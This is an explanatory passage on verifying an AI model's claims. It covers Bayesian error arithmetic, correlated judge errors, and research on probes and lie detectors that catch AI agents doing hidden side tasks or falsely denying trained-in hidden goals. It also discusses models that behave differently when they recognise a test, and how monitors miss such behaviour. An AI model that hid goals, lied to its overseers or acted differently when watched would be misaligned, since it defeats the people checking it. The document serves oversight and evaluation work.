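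| 5. The model reported everything against the plan | Compare the report with the documents the model opened | Plant objections, read the chain of thought and run a lie detector | Unverified, with any omissions listed |

The manager may not need to verify claim 4. If the plan is worth its cost whether the cause is stray current or acidic soil, she can go ahead without checking. If the plan only makes sense for stray current, hiring a corrosion engineer to check is probably worth the fee.

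### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a claim is false after it has passed a check. Suppose, for example, that 10% of the model's claims are false, and a source check passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it passes 855 of the 900 true ones and 10 of the 100 false ones, so about 1.2% of the claims that pass are false (10 out of 865).

The same calculation is shorter with odds. Before the check, the odds that a claim is true are 9 to 1. A pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which gives 85.5 to 1.

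Now suppose she has only a detector that reads activations and is right 65% of the time on both true and false claims. It passes 585 true claims and 35 false ones, so 5.6% of those that pass are false. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.86. A third of the claims that fail the source check are true, compared with 83% of those that fail the detector.

These results depend heavily on the starting rate. If half of the claims were false, 9.5% of those that passed the same source check would be false. Nobody knows the starting rate for hard-to-verify claims, so the manager should try several rates and see whether her decision changes.

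She can also use the arithmetic to decide whether to pay for a second check. If wrongly accepting a claim would waste £2 million, a 1.2% chance of error means an expected loss of about £23,000. A second check that catches 90% of the remaining false claims is worth about £21,000, ignoring any true claims it rejects. If only £50,000 were at stake, the same check would be worth about £520.

Lie detectors face a harder version of this problem because lies may be rare. The Apollo probe's corrected figures show it catching 73.2% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1 statement in 1,000 is a lie, a detector with those rates would catch about 73 of the 100 lies in 100,000 statements and raise 999 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms would be correct. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, finding those 73 lies would take about 89 hours. That may be acceptable for a developer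 looking for sabotage, but a single alarm doesn't prove that a statement is a lie.

### When two checks share mistakes

If the source check and the 65% detector made independent mistakes, the odds that a claim passing both was true would be 9 × 9.5 × 1.86, or about 159 to 1. In that case, 0.6% of such claims would be false.

But suppose the ten false claims that pass the source check all come from a flawed study that the model also learned from. The model represents those claims as true, so the detector passes all ten. It can still catch 65% of false claims overall if it catches 65 of the other 90. It also rejects 35% of the true claims that passed the source check, so the manager loses 299 of them and keeps about 556. Of the claims that pass both checks, 1.8% are false, compared with 1.2% after the source check alone.

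AI judges often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent errors.

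Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 give 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed strongly on many items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Two other sets of questions gave similar numbers of effective votes.

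*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models did worse on questions about Colombian law than the best single model, answering 84.3% correctly compared with 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

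Using better models as judges won't necessarily reduce the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that judges don't disagree when they all make the same error, so an overseer can't find these errors by looking for disagreement.

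*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) defines the overlap on cases with trusted answers, where it can be measured. The manager could run both of her checks on 100 claims she knows to be false and count how many pass both. If the checks' errors were independent, the expected count would be 3.5. If nine pass, she should use 9% in her calculation. She has no such set for claim 4, so she has to consider what could cause each check to fail. A voltage reading and a model's argument would go wrong for different reasons, while two models' arguments might go wrong for the same reason.

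### What access to internals adds

Researchers call a monitor that reads only text "black-box" and one that reads activations "white-box". In a 2025 study, Parrack and others measured how much adding a white-box probe improves a black-box monitor. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the study also confirmed that such probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. Later results suggest that the improvement depends on what the overseer wants to find out.

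The best evidence for probes comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations. In most of these, the text alone shows whether the model's last statement is false. They then used the probes to monitor AI agents doing computer tasks, some of which also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, their program added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

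In one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. In another set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These gaps are small, but AUROC covers every threshold, and an overseer can only use thresholds with few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's bad steps than a text monitor did.

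The comparison is somewhat biased towards the probes. The text monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, and some commercial models did badly because their providers blocked many of the requests. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same data they used for testing. The probes cost far less to run than a large model that rereads every transcript, which is a good reason to use them for screening even if the true gain in accuracy is smaller than the comparison suggests.

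Probes can also help where the text contains no evidence. Two versions of a model may deny a hidden goal in the same way when only one has it. Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes to separate the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models trained to hide something, their probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one. Seven of these models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse on them, so the larger training set and new probe designs seem to have improved detection.

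Much of this signal was available without a probe. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the model's own probabilities for admitting and denying, the median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. An overseer who can see output probabilities but not activations may therefore lose little in this kind of test. Even the better probe would raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare. In the test with matching denials, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest statements. If 1 statement in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3% of its alarms would be right.

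In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials when the prompt identified the user as a business customer, but only 2% when it identified the user as a free user. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when talking to free users. A developer checking claim 5 should therefore ask the question about omitted objections in the same conversation that produced the report.

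Access to internals adds much less when overseers want to know whether an answer is correct. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's activations on the question, and others read a different model's. On full sets of questions, reading the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe could do well by recognising hard questions. On the questions where the models differed, reading the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for maths.

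*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that, after accounting for difficulty, activations early in a model's reasoning added little information about whether its answers to different questions were right. They could still help separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. So the manager might use a probe to choose between two of the model's answers to one question, but should be more cautious about using one to decide whether claim 4 is true.

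In open-ended investigations, the results are mixed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent interview 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and make ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needed no access to internals, raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many varied openings for the model under study to continue. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and made almost no difference on another. Some tools found useful evidence that the agent ignored or couldn't separate from noise, so a better investigator might have more success with them.

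### How far to rely on internals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay for looking inside models, partly because it might let developers block misuse systematically instead of finding each weakness by trial and error. A common argument for this work is that a deceptive AI system could tell its overseers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder.

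Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replies in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that this argument holds the two kinds of evidence to different standards. He used to accept the argument, but now points out that methods for reading internals also make errors, and that failing to find deception doesn't prove there is none. He expects neither kind of method to reach very high reliability, which he puts at roughly 99.9%, against systems far more capable than people. He still wants to use interpretability alongside other methods, as a source of "de-correlated signal". In a talk later that year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's move from trying to understand whole models to work they can test on current ones.

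The best reply to Nanda's essay came from a reader, who argued that companies train their products to sound friendly much more heavily than researchers train the models in their experiments. Text from real products may therefore be less informative, compared with internals, than experiments suggest. Nanda agreed in principle but thinks some text-based methods could still work after such training. His case for combining methods depends on the methods making different errors, which researchers can measure. The results on identical denials support his case, but those on predicting correct answers mostly don't.

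A second position is that overseers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is trustworthy or only appears to be. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this argument formally. Any test covers finitely many situations, and a model may pick up signs that it is being tested. Two models can therefore behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, and overseers can't tell from a perfect record which of the two they have. To illustrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when the prompt made clear that it was a test and to behave differently when the same intent was only implied. He concludes that overseers need evidence beyond behaviour, such as internal signals.

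For claim 5, this means a model could report every planted objection to an invented repair plan because it recognised the plan as invented. The manager can make the test harder to recognise by planting an objection among the files for a real report.

Defenders of testing can answer that the theorem rules out certainty but not useful evidence. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests find failures and put an upper bound on how often they occur under the tested conditions. As with random tests of a program, a long run of passes makes a high failure rate unlikely, provided that the tests resemble the model's real work and the model can't tell them apart from it. Reading internals has the same problem, because researchers also validate probes on a finite set of test models. The manager can also check the study in claim 1 without knowing whether the model is trustworthy.

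A third position focuses on the arrangements around the model. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining a model's internals should not be the deciding condition for using it. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains work, because they rely on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Detecting a problem inside a model also doesn't fix it. The paper cites a clinical study with a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internals and how well its output reflected them.

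Konrad and colleagues propose a measure called verification coverage, which asks six questions about a particular use of a model:

- Does the real use fall within the approved task?
- Can somebody check the outputs?
- Will anyone notice failures after release?
- Is a named person or organisation responsible?
- Can affected people appeal?
- Are there agreed conditions for stopping?

The overall score is the lowest of the answers, each counted as 1 or 0, so a single "no" blocks approval however well the model scores elsewhere. Post-release monitoring is often missing. The paper cites a review in which only 62 of 692 approved medical AI devices had documents that included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

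Supporters of interpretability object that a model's deceptive aims may be visible only in its internals. Konrad and colleagues agree that inspecting internals is plausibly the most direct evidence of such aims, but say it is not enough to approve a use. Claims like claim 4, which the staff have no good way to check, are harder for them to address. Under their rule, the model may not act alone in such cases but may advise a named person who makes the decision. If that person can't judge the advice, naming them makes someone accountable but doesn't make the decision more likely to be right.

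### What a verification record should state

Most of the six questions also apply to a single claim, so the utility can adapt them for its records. An entry should let a colleague repeat the check and see what it did not settle. The entry for claim 1 might look like this.

| The record states | Entry for claim 1 |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | Epoxy coating halves corrosion on the city's buried mains |
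| Where it came from | The model's name and version, the prompt and the date |
| What depends on it | The decision to buy coating for all the mains |
| The check and who did it | The manager read the full study, obtained from the journal |
| What the check found | Corrosion halved after a year on flat steel plates in salt water |
| How often a false claim would pass | Not measured |
| What the checks have in common | The model's summary and the manager's check rely on the same study |
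| Status | Supported for plates in salt water, unverified for pipes in clay |
| Who is responsible and how to object | The manager, with objections to the chief engineer |
| What would reopen it | A retraction, a trial in clay or results from the utility's own buried plates |

An honest "not measured" is better than an error rate borrowed from another subject. For claim 5, the record should list the documents the model opened, the objections the manager planted and any detector's false-alarm rate, and should state "no omission found" rather than "complete". Whoever summarises the report for the utility's board should copy the status along with the claim, since the board probably won't read the record.
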